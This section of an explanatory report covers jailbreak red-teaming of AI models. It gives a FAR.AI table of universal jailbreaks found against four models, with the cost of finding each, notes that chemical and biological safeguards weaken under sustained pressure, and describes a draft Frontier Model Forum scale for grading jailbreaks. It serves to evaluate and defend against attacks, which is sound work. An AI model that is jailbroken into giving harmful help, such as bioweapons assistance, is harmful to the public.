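For Google, the most useful evidence comes from an outside test. The nonprofit FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks on each of four models, built from more than 60 publicly documented techniques. It counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on over three-quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as biological weapons. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) gives these results:

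| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The test covers each model together with its safeguards, so the results may only partly reflect the detectors. FAR.AI had also red-teamed earlier versions of Anthropic's classifiers, which may have prepared Anthropic for some of these attacks. FAR.AI describes the standard as a minimum. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan found through its tracker that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

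The public record of jailbreaks is probably also incomplete. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report the jailbreaks they find to companies.

### Grading a breach

The dispute over Fable 5 showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak is. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft rating for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from 0 to 3:

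- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what other tools already offer.
- **Capability scope** is the range of tasks it works for.
- **Ease of deployment** is how little skill and effort it takes to use.
- **Ease of discovery** is how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

The first two scores measure severity and the others measure likelihood, and together they give a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how much the other scores can change the rating. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the draft before then.

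If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, that bypass would score zero for capability gain, even if it completely defeated the classifier. Scoring bypasses this way makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but it also gives companies a reason to argue that other models can do the same.

The comparison with other tools also changes over time. Anthropic's draft scale from July gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. This jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects it. If average ratings fall over the next few years, the cause may be better detectors or improvements in attackers' other tools.
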